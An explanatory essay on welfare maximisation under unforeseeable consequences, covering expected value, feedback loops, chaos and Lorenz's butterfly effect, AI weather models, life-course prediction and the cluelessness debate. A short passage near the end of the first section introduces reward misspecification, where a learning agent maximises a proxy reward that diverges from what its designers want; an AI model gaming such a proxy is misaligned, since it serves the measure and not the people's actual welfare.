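# Maximising welfare when the consequences cannot be foreseen

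## What a welfare maximiser has to know

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, which holds that an act is right only if no alternative would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Many later versions replace pleasure with welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. To act on such a view, a government choosing a tax or a charity choosing a project must forecast what each option would lead to. These forecasts often fail when causes feed back on one another, take years to show their effects, or act through other people's decisions.

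The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic doctrine into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. One is that only the best available option is right, so improving on the status quo is not enough. Another concerns what makes consequences good. A theory of value is welfarist if everything it counts as valuable is a matter of individual welfare. A planner can apply such a theory by using a welfare objective, which assigns each possible outcome a number for the welfare in it, and looking for the option with the highest number.

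The classic doctrine also holds that an act's actual consequences determine whether it is right, a claim many consequentialists reject. Suppose Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who then dies in a freak accident on the road. On this view, Alice acted wrongly, though nobody should blame her. Those who find this absurd usually judge acts by their expected value instead, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

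EV = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + …

In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) calculates the expected value of an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3. The result is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If doing nothing is worth 0, the act has a higher expected value than doing nothing, even though it is more likely to do harm than good. If the chance of the good outcome fell from 40% to 37%, the expected value would be negative.

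In *Cluelessness*, Greaves calls one act objectively better than another if its consequences are better, and subjectively better if their expected value is higher by the agent's own probabilities at the time. Philosophers still dispute which standard should define right action. Only expected value can help someone who still has to choose, and even that may not help if the unknown effects of an act far outweigh the known ones, a worry philosophers call cluelessness.

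### The standard and the method

On the standard defence, utilitarianism does not require anyone to calculate all the consequences of every act, for everyone, for all time. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that the old objection that nobody could do this, and objections like it, confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A criterion of rightness determines which acts are right, whether or not anyone can apply it when deciding. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. The two can differ without contradiction. For example, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about returns. Bentham did not expect people to run through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment.

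Hooker goes further and argues that calculating expected values is a bad procedure for everyday decisions. Gathering information takes time. A commuter who spends months researching two cheap bicycles, and meanwhile spends an extra forty-five minutes a day walking to work, loses more than he could gain by choosing the better one. People also calculate badly in a hurry and bias the figures in their own favour, and they know that others do the same. If your neighbours would break a promise whenever they had convinced themselves that breaking it had the higher expected value, you would be wise to spend a lot of effort protecting yourself from them. According to Hooker, nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend a procedure made up mostly of familiar rules against violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking.

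Critics object that this leaves consequentialism with no practical role, since agents then ignore it whenever they make a real decision. Its defenders answer that the criterion still helps people choose among procedures and improve them with experience. That seems right, but choosing a procedure by its results requires a forecast, so the same ignorance affects that choice too. The argument that calculation isn't worth the effort also weakens as the stakes rise. Choosing the better of two bicycles gains little, whereas a ministry comparing energy policies for a whole country can pay for years of analysis and still gain more than it spends. Common-sense morality also offers no guidance on how many power stations to build, so planners on that scale have to calculate, or at least do something close to it.

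### What goes into the sum

A planner who calculates needs a list of the options, a causal model, probabilities, a time horizon and a correct measure of welfare. Hooker lists four things a maximiser might not know: the alternatives, their possible consequences, and the values and probabilities of those consequences. The causal model, an account of what affects what, supplies the possible consequences by letting the planner work out where an untried option might lead.

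The time horizon belongs on the list separately because changing it can reverse a ranking. The United States long had a policy of putting out forest fires. Over one summer, putting out a fire looks like a gain. Over decades, as Sterman (2001) describes in *System Dynamics Modeling*, dead wood that small fires would have cleared builds up and feeds larger, hotter ones. Classic consequentialism sets no horizon and counts every later effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry raises a narrower version, which would count only the effects that follow without another person's voluntary act or a coincidence intervening. This would make forecasting much easier, but it would leave out harm that arrives through other people's choices, which is a large share of the harm policymakers should know about.

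A welfare maximiser also needs a measure of welfare, which no forecast can supply. Philosophers have proposed pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, and lists of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Each has its difficulties. Satisfying a preference can harm someone, for example, if she wants to drink a glass of acid because she thinks it is beer. Once planners have settled how to measure the welfare in one life, they must still decide how to combine the welfare of different lives. A government might be deciding whether to offer free contraceptives. Without them, the population will grow and crowding will leave each person worse off, but every additional person will still have a life with more good than bad in it, and total welfare will be higher. A planner who maximises total welfare will refuse the programme and one who maximises average welfare will adopt it, even though they agree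 on every fact.

Leaving out one effect can do as much damage as choosing the wrong measure. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who wants to eradicate an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She can release a moth that may eat it, or carry on uprooting it by hand. She considers two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the pear and one in which it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eradication is worth +10, a failed release −2 for the wasted resources, and the status quo 0, and that the chance of the moth eating the pear is 60%.

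- Status quo: 0
- Release, as she sees it: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −2) = 5.2
- Release, with a 20% chance that the moth also ravages native plants (−40): 5.2 + (0.2 × −40) = −2.8

The ranking reverses even though every figure in her own sum was correct, and with a harm of that size, any probability above 13% is enough to reverse it. In the real episode, in Australia in the 1920s, the moth wiped out the cactus. Other biological pest controls in the country went badly, which suggests that this good result was partly luck and is poor evidence that anyone knew the full list of effects.

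### Feedback and delay

A causal model that runs from a decision to a result and stops there leaves out feedback. A feedback loop is a chain of causes through which a change in a quantity leads to further change in that same quantity. A reinforcing loop amplifies the original change. For example, one firm cuts its price to win customers, its rivals cut theirs in response, and the firm has to cut again. A balancing loop counteracts the original change. When manufacturers lower the nicotine in cigarettes, smokers make up the dose by smoking more cigarettes and inhaling more deeply, and so take in more carcinogens than before. Sterman calls it policy resistance when a system's response to an intervention defeats the intervention.

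Real systems contain loops of both kinds, and which of them dominates can change over time. Sterman's example is a new product that spreads by word of mouth. Suppose A people out of a population of N have bought it and P = N − A have not. Each person has c contacts a month, and a contact between a buyer and a non-buyer produces a sale with probability i. Then

new buyers per month = i × c × P × (A / N).

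While A, the number of people who have bought, is small, each buyer leads others to buy and sales grow almost exponentially. But every sale also shrinks P, the number who have yet to buy. Once half the population has bought, monthly sales start to fall, even though neither the product nor the customers have changed. A manager who assumed that sales would keep rising in a straight line or, worse, exponentially would build too many factories.

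Delay is the time between a decision and its effect on the state of the system. In a shower with a long pipe, you turn the tap because the water is cold, nothing happens, you turn it further, and then you scald yourself. Delay makes a balancing loop overshoot and swing, because people go on correcting after they have already done enough. Sterman cites research in which people ignored delays that the experimenters had told them about. People do poorly on simpler problems too. Graduate students at an elite business school, given a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked to draw the amount in the tub, averaged 46%. This gives some idea of how well people do by intuition alone, though a government department with a modelling staff might do better.

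### Effects that nobody wanted and effects that nobody could see

An unintended effect is one the agent was not aiming at, while an unforeseeable effect is one the agent could not have predicted with any reasonable confidence. People often use the words interchangeably and so overlook the many effects that are unintended but foreseen. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend the nausea but expects it and accepts it for the sake of the cure. Many policies also have harmful side effects that officials foresaw and judged worth accepting.

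The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the intermediate cases with a family and some rotten meat. Bob feeds it to his children without noticing the rot, which he would have seen had he paid attention. Carol notices, does not want to buy more, and serves it hoping for the best. Their son Don, who knows nothing about food, gives it to his little sister. None of them intends the illness. Carol alone foresees it; Bob could have; Don could not, although a better-informed person in his place would have. When a policy misfires, then, it matters whether the planner resembled Carol, Bob or Don, because more research would have helped only Bob and perhaps Don. (The sociologist Robert Merton drew up a list of reasons for such oversights in 1936.)

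Greaves adds that, for anyone working with expected value, foreseeable effects include both those an agent can predict with confidence and unlikely effects that the agent has clear reason to think are more probable under one option than another. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a reactor accident is foreseeable in this sense.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

A planner faces risk when she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and uncertainty when she can list the outcomes but doesn't know their probabilities. Stefánsson uses the terms this way in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, following the economist Frank Knight's usage of 1921. A gambler at a European roulette table faces risk because she knows that the probability of the ball landing on number 5 is 1/37. Someone betting on a football match faces uncertainty. She knows the match can end in a home win, an away win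 or a draw, but she doesn't know the probability of each, since a striker may get injured or a bad-tempered midfielder sent off. The boundary between risk and uncertainty depends partly on what it is sensible to treat as known. A patient who learns that an operation succeeded in 99% of a million similar cases may reasonably act as if her own chance were 99%, whatever the true figure for her body.

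Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possible outcomes. Stefánsson's example is solar geo-engineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, which plausibly has consequences that nobody has yet considered. People can also be unaware of some of their options. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the climate played no part in the choice between water and coal, and wind and solar power were not considered. The decision was arguably right, but the people who made it did not know that the climate was one of the best reasons for it.

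Unawareness can also be ordinary. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection, so absent-mindedness counts as unawareness. The essay *Unawareness as a computational constraint* gives an example from chess, in which a capture that wins a pawn looks like the best move until the player notices that a knight is pinned, which makes the capture a blunder. Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules fix every legal move in advance and a computer can search further, whereas there is no such list of the effects of a new technology.

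Under risk, the planner puts the known probabilities into the expected-value sum. Under uncertainty, she has to use her own probabilities, or a range of them, but she can test whether her ranking stays the same when she changes the figures. An outcome she has not thought of has no term in the sum. Leaving it out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, and adjusting the other probabilities will not bring it in. Steele and Stefánsson argue that she can still predict that she will become aware of more possibilities, even though she cannot predict which, and allow for that when she chooses.

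### Five ways to fail

A welfare maximiser can fail because small errors grow. Some systems have sensitive dependence, meaning that tiny differences at the start become large differences later, so even a correct model eventually makes very wrong predictions if its starting measurements are slightly off. A maximiser can also act again before its last action has taken effect, or overlook a causal link, as the conservationist did with the native plants. It can forget that people react, so that a policy or even a published forecast changes the behaviour it was based on.

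The remaining way a planner can fail is by maximising the wrong objective. A planner who foresees every consequence and picks the option with the highest score may still make people worse off if the score measures something other than their welfare.

Research on artificial intelligence has a vocabulary for this, because the designers of an AI system often have to write down its objective. A learning agent is a program that improves its choices by acting and observing the results. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers give an agent to maximise in place of the welfare it stands for. When the reward does not match what the designers want, researchers call this reward misspecification. A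 ministry that ranks schools by exam marks is also using a proxy, and a school can raise its marks by teaching children more or by persuading the weakest pupils not to sit the exam.

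## Weather forecasts and the growth of small errors

Meteorologists know the physical laws that govern the atmosphere, measure its state every day, and learn within a week or two whether a forecast was right. Few planners have these advantages. Even so, nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon three months from now. Sensitive dependence is a large part of the reason.

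Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, encountered the growth of small errors in 1961 while working with a simulated atmosphere of a dozen variables. As Campbell (2025) recounts in *National Geographic*, Lorenz repeated a run with one value rounded from .506127 to .506 and got a dramatically different forecast. The rounding changed the value by about one part in four thousand.

### How fast an error grows

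Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the problem to three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting conditions always produce the same outcome. Yet the simulated fluid's circulation switched direction at irregular intervals and never settled into a repeating cycle.

Lorenz then gave a general reason why such systems are hard to predict. A system that stays within fixed bounds must sooner or later come very close to a state it has been in before. If neighbouring states stayed close together, the system would then more or less repeat its own history. So in a system that never repeats itself, neighbouring states must drift apart. Lorenz concluded that nobody could forecast the weather of the sufficiently distant future by any method without knowing the present exactly. He admitted that the atmosphere's failure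 to repeat itself was not a mathematical certainty, since people have observed it for only a limited time.

A rule from the same paper makes the growth easy to follow. Lorenz noticed that each peak in one of his variables almost fixed the height of the next peak, and he idealised the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below ½, double it. If it is above ½, double it and subtract the result from 2. Here are two sequences that start 0.001 apart:

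| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.796 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.368 | 0.736 | 0.528 |
| Gap | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.128 |

The gap doubles at every step. Two steps later the first sequence is at 0.400 and the second at 0.112, and knowing one no longer helps much in guessing the other.

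The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. An error of size ε at the start becomes roughly ε × e^(λt) after a time t. A positive λ means sensitive dependence; in the doubling rule it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If a forecast stops being useful once its error reaches some tolerated size Δ, the predictability horizon T follows by solving for the time:

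T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ / ε)

Suppose that errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and that a forecaster measures temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The error can double five times before it is too large, so the horizon is ten days. Instruments a thousand times better would add ln(1000) / 0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. (The formula applies while errors are small. Growth slows as the forecast and the real weather come to differ as much as two randomly chosen days.)

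In 1963 Lorenz did not know how fast small errors grew in the real atmosphere, and wrote that the limit on forecasting might be a few days or a few centuries. By the time of his 1972 talk *Predictability*, which asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, simulations had led him to estimate that small errors in the large features of the weather doubled in about three days. On that figure alone, each halving of the measurement error would extend forecasts by about three days, and good forecasts several weeks ahead looked possible.

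### Why better measurement stops helping

Lorenz had already found a reason to doubt this. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts and single clouds up to cyclones a thousand kilometres across, and the smaller ones change faster. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours. Once they are large, they disturb the bigger patterns around them. After a day or so the forecast has errors in the cyclones too, and these grow as if they had been there from the start. Halving the errors in the fine detail would be a huge undertaking and would extend the forecast by only hours.

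Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, works through the argument, which Lorenz first published in 1969. The best global physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect and such a model gives good forecasts for seven days. A bigger computer lets the forecaster halve the width of the boxes. But errors at the newly visible scale grow faster than those at the old one. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds three and a half days, the next halving adds half of that, and so on:

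7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

In the three-equation system of 1963, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like by making the initial error small enough, but in the 1969 system, no forecast can extend past the fourteenth day unless the initial error is zero. Palmer calls this limit the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitive dependence. When he wrote, nobody had proved that the full equations of fluid motion have such a limit.

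The two-week figure is open to dispute. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, trace it to a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days. They also argue that whether such a series has a finite sum depends on how the modeller divides the range of scales. A referee replied that the physics of turbulence determines the division, because an eddy's lifetime scales as a power of its size. The referee's argument seems stronger, though showing that the sum is finite does not show that it is two weeks.

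Most forecasts today go wrong because of errors larger than any a butterfly could introduce. Lorenz attributed most forecast errors of his time to gaps in the observation of large features and to faults in the models. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar view after studying simulations of two winter storms, in which errors at the largest scales dominated. Lorenz's 1969 limit on prediction would restrict forecasts only once forecasters had removed most of these larger errors.

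### AI models without butterflies

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state some hours later. Developers train it on about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, and make longer forecasts by feeding each output back in. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. Few people expected this. One older estimate was that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of records.

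The same networks lack the butterfly effect. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial error a thousand times smaller. In a physics-based model, the tiny errors grew very rapidly at first, which offset much of the reduction. Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model, did not show this rapid early growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same in every AI weather model they tested. The networks are still chaotic, since small errors in them grow exponentially. But the growth rate does not rise as the errors get smaller, so the networks resemble Lorenz's three equations of 1963 more than his 1969 model of the atmosphere.

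Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Their network gave useful results 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future, even though backward prediction should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing wipe out small differences as time goes forward, and a calculation in reverse makes them grow extremely fast.

They explain all of this by coarse-graining, describing a system by its larger, slower features and leaving out the small, fast ones. Reanalysis data do not show individual gusts or small clouds, and the networks usually learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart, so a thunderstorm can form and dissipate between two snapshots. A network can still learn how storms affect the large-scale pattern on average. Because it never computes individual storms, it makes no errors about them that could spread to larger scales.

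One test of the explanation used Lorenz 96, a set of equations for which complete data exist and which couples 8 large, slow variables to 256 small, fast ones. Networks of identical design were trained on versions of its history that differed in completeness. Those trained on the complete history behaved like the true system: tiny errors grew explosively, and running the networks backwards failed. Their forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables. In the networks trained on snapshots, the Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about one-eighth of its value in the true system. By the horizon formula, that would make the horizon about eight times longer for the same initial and tolerated errors.

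They then tested Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They counted a forecast as skilful until the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in the large-scale pattern fell to 0.6. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. With the 1-hour steps, tiny errors now grew much as in the butterfly effect, fastest at small scales and then spreading to larger ones.

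The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than it looks. A network with 1-hour steps runs 24 times for each simulated day and can add a little error each time, which might account for much of the lost skill. Part of the rapid growth also came from unphysical behaviour near the poles, though the pattern remained when Hassanzadeh and colleagues left out the high latitudes. They do not claim to have recovered the real butterfly effect, since even hourly reanalysis leaves out a great deal. The Lorenz 96 experiments are stronger evidence because networks trained on the slow variables alone showed no butterfly effect even at the shortest time step, while networks also trained on the fast variables did.

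These networks may miss the butterfly effect because each gives a single forecast rather than a range. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four probabilistic AI models, which use random noise to produce many possible futures. They compared 50 forecasts from each with the 50-member ensemble of the European weather centre's physics-based model. In all four AI models, the differences between forecasts spread towards larger scales over time, as they should, but small-scale differences did not show the expected rapid early growth. The evidence for this missing growth is thin, because it comes from a single starting date and because the small-scale differences in three of the four models were already near their maximum size at the outset. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, began with small enough differences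 for a real test, and they did not grow as expected. The three purely data-driven models also failed to reproduce the way energy moves from small scales to large ones.

A model can forecast the large-scale weather better by leaving out real detail. But AI weather models do poorly on extreme events without precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that this coarse-graining may be partly responsible. For someone maximising expected welfare, forecasting a rare hurricane well may matter more than slightly better forecasts on a hundred ordinary days.

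Other work with AI models suggests that the horizon for large-scale weather could lie well beyond two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for starting conditions from which GraphCast, another AI model, would best reproduce the weather that actually followed. The altered conditions cut its ten-day error by 86% on average, and its forecasts kept some skill for about 30 days. Nobody could issue such a forecast, because finding the right starting conditions requires knowing the later weather. The same conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, so part of the change may have compensated for faults peculiar to GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model instead of the starting conditions, and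 the forecasts improved by a similar amount. A planner whose forecast has failed has the same difficulty telling whether the data or the model was at fault, since improving either might have corrected the forecast.

### What remains predictable

Someone who cannot forecast the weather in Chicago on 14 July can still be confident that July will be warmer than January. Lorenz noted in 1963 that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even when its details are not, and in 1972 that weekly rainfall or average temperature might be predictable further ahead than the weather pattern of any one day. Many decisions require only statistics of this kind. A city deciding how large to build its storm drains needs to know how often heavy rain falls, but not on which dates.

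Forecasters can also estimate how far to trust a particular forecast. They run an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from almost identical starts, and compare how far apart they end up. How far ahead the weather can be predicted varies with the state of the atmosphere, so the spread is narrow in some weeks and wide in others. Palmer describes how relief agencies, which used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine, now use the resulting probabilities. They set a threshold in advance by weighing costs against benefits, and act when the forecast probability exceeds it. In an invented example, sending supplies early costs $1 million and saves $5 million if a flood comes, so the agency should send them whenever the probability of a flood is above 20%. Some shipments will turn out to be unnecessary, but the agency will still do better on average than if it waited for certainty.

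Sensitive dependence by itself gives no reason to expect good or harm from an act. Lorenz noted at the start of his 1972 talk that if the flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and so can every other flap by every other butterfly. He proposed that over the years such disturbances change the order in which tornadoes occur but not how often they occur. Learning that walking to the shop will alter next month's weather therefore doesn't help you decide whether to go. Whether one can treat such effects as cancelling out in expectation is a question for the next case, a bandit's mercy. But large, lasting interventions, such as clearing a forest or adding greenhouse gases to the air, can change the averages themselves, and a planner may be able to foresee that change without being able to foresee a single storm.

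### Predicting the course of a life

Small accidents can have large results in society too, but social scientists cannot calculate limits on prediction in the same way. They have no equations of motion to run twice from nearly identical starts, so they cannot measure a Lyapunov exponent for a career or a marriage. They can measure how accurately people predict such outcomes.

The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a study that followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, with extra weight on births to unmarried mothers. Interviewers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. The organisers gave competitors the data up to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, material hardship in the household and whether a caregiver had lost a job. The organisers split the data into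 a training set, a set for ranking entries during the competition, and a test set for the final scores (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). Hundreds of researchers took part over five months.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 work on the validity of such tests, gives the results for the 160 models that the teams submitted, using data on more than 4,200 families. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. Since R² measures the reduction in squared error, a score of 0.23 means the typical error was only about 12% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for every family. For job loss, the typical error was less than 2% smaller.

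Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, add that the best entries only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert. In October 2026 they reported a much larger test on the same study, to check whether the organisers had picked six unusually difficult outcomes. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15, from breakfast habits to household income. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure was typically little better than a very simple one.

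These results fit the idea that lives are chaotic, but they fit other explanations about as well. A few thousand families is a small sample for fitting models with more than 15,000 candidate variables, and Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of it, keeping the rest for a final check. The survey may not have measured the factors that mattered. Some causes, such as a factory closing five years later, did not yet exist when the children were 9, so no measurement of the child could have revealed them. Hardt and Recht suggest that life courses may be inherently unpredictable over six years, and also point out that machine learning works best when the future resembles the past. Larger datasets or newer methods may do better. Unlike clouds, people can also respond to predictions about themselves.

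How much this matters depends on what the planner has to predict. A child-protection agency that ranks families by risk needs accurate predictions about individuals, and predictions with scores like these are not accurate enough. A ministry deciding how much to spend on free school meals needs to know roughly how many children will be poor, which may still be predictable when R² for individual families is low. The Challenge did not test forecasts of such totals, and they can fail too, because a recession may push thousands of families into hardship at once.

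## A bandit's mercy and the unforeseeable effects of one act

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit called Richard who raids a village in southern Germany a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman suggests that by consequentialist standards Richard should perhaps have killed her, since the millions of people Hitler killed are also victims of Richard's mercy. Shiller quotes the story at length in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*.

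The family connection is more plausible than it looks. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and so on, which gives about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) lines of descent over a hundred generations. Far fewer people than that were alive in Angie's day, so the lines must run through the same people many times over. Shiller concludes that most people of that era who had any twentieth-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler. By the same reasoning, many of the people who fought Hitler would also have owed their existence to Angie's survival.

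### Lenman's argument

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the argument in nine steps. The core of it is this:

1. An act that affects who is born usually has vast effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
3. So the foreseeable effects of these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual effects.
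4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly, and the theory cannot guide them.

The remaining steps apply this to Hitler. The Holocaust changed who was born afterwards on an enormous scale, so by step 5 a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler was wrong to start it. Since anyone can tell that he was, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

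An example from Greaves illustrates the claim about trivial acts in step 2. You stop on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, you are both in slightly different places than you would have been, and you delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, does different things for a lifetime, and has different descendants. This resembles the sensitive dependence on initial conditions that limits weather forecasts.

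Some philosophers have hoped that such effects fade. G. E. Moore raised the idea cautiously in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart later compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose identity depends on the act is more likely to grow than to shrink with each generation.

An act's good and bad later effects mostly cancel out, but the remainder grows with the number of effects. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the rest. Their total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and with a million such effects, about 800. The remainder soon exceeds the value of helping one person across one road. Greaves therefore concedes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident which of two acts will in fact have the better consequences.

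### Why the expected value survives

Greaves defends consequentialism by turning to expected value. In simple cluelessness, an agent has no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects favour one act over the other. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but for any story in which it does, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Let p be the probability of each story and D the harm the dictator would do. The two stories together change the expected value of helping, compared with not helping, by

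(p × −D) + (p × D) = 0.

If every unforeseeable effect has a counterpart like this, only the foreseeable effects make a difference to the expected value.

To put numbers on it, suppose that helping brings a visible benefit of 1, and that the unforeseeable effects add a random amount that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x,

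expected gain from helping = 1 + 0 = 1

chance that helping is in fact better = Φ(1 / 1,000) ≈ 50.04%.

Raising the standard deviation to a million brings the chance down to 50.00004% but leaves the expected gain at 1.

Lenman thinks a reason so small beside the hidden stakes must be extremely weak. Chappell, in a post also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that a reason's strength depends on the absolute size of the benefit, so saving a child's life is worth just as much when a great deal else depends on the act in ways nobody can see. Chappell adds that people who maximise expected value are not trying to raise their chance of doing the best thing, a point taken from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Suppose a doctor can prescribe a drug that will certainly relieve most of a patient's symptoms, or one of two others. One of those two would cure him and the other would kill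 him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the first drug, even though it has no chance of being the best choice.

Lenman also objects to treating two cases alike just because an act's hidden effects have an expected value of zero in both. In one, the agent knows that the act will change nothing important. In the other, she knows that it will change a great deal but has no idea whether for better or worse. Chappell agrees that the cases differ, but thinks the difference should affect how the agent feels and how much she wants further information, not what she chooses if she cannot get any.

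### The principle of indifference

The calculation with the dictator gave both stories the same probability. To justify this, Greaves relies on the principle of indifference, which holds that you should consider two possibilities equally likely if your evidence gives you no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its unrestricted form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into red and not red, the principle gives red a probability of ½. If you divide them into ten colours, it gives red a probability of 1/10, and that figure depends on whether you count turquoise as a separate colour.

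Many philosophers have given up the principle because of this contradiction. Greaves answers that it refutes the general version but leaves room for narrower ones. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should still think heads as likely as tails. Medical researchers often start from a flat prior, which treats a range of possibilities as equally likely before seeing any data. A patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing what the doctor says a test result means. Greaves admits that nobody can yet say exactly which narrower principle is correct, but thinks one clearly applies to the old lady's case, because the stories come in matching pairs.

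Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, is sceptical of the principle even there. Chappell tries to do without it. On his view, the possibility that the rescued child will be the ancestor of another Hitler is no reason against the rescue unless the rescue raises the risk of such a dictator. The estimate of one life saved therefore stands. This doesn't quite avoid the principle, because leaving the estimate alone amounts to giving all other effects an expected value of zero. Still, anyone who thought it 90% likely that the dictator would follow from helping rather than from not helping would need a reason, and there isn't one. So Greaves seems to be right about purely accidental effects.

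It is harder to say how many real cases are purely accidental. Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness from complex cluelessness, in which there are conflicting reasons to expect systematic effects. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that this distinction breaks down. For example, old ladies might often tell their grandchildren about kindnesses they have received, in which case helping one has a systematic effect. If the stories only make the children kinder, this is another reason to help. It becomes a source of cluelessness when there is also a reason against helping, such as a tendency for the same stories to make children too trusting of strangers. Considerations like these are easy to find for almost any act, so Yim has a point. A case may look simple only because nobody has thought about it for long. But the timing of conceptions remains accidental however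 long one thinks, and Lenman's argument was mostly about such effects.

### Patterns of action

The odds improve when many people do the same thing. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that this is reason enough to recommend them. The earlier example shows how this could work. If the hidden effects of different acts are independent, the total visible benefit grows in proportion to the number of acts, while the standard deviation of the total hidden effect grows only with the square root of that number.

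| Number of acts | Expected total gain | Standard deviation | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 50.04% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 84% |
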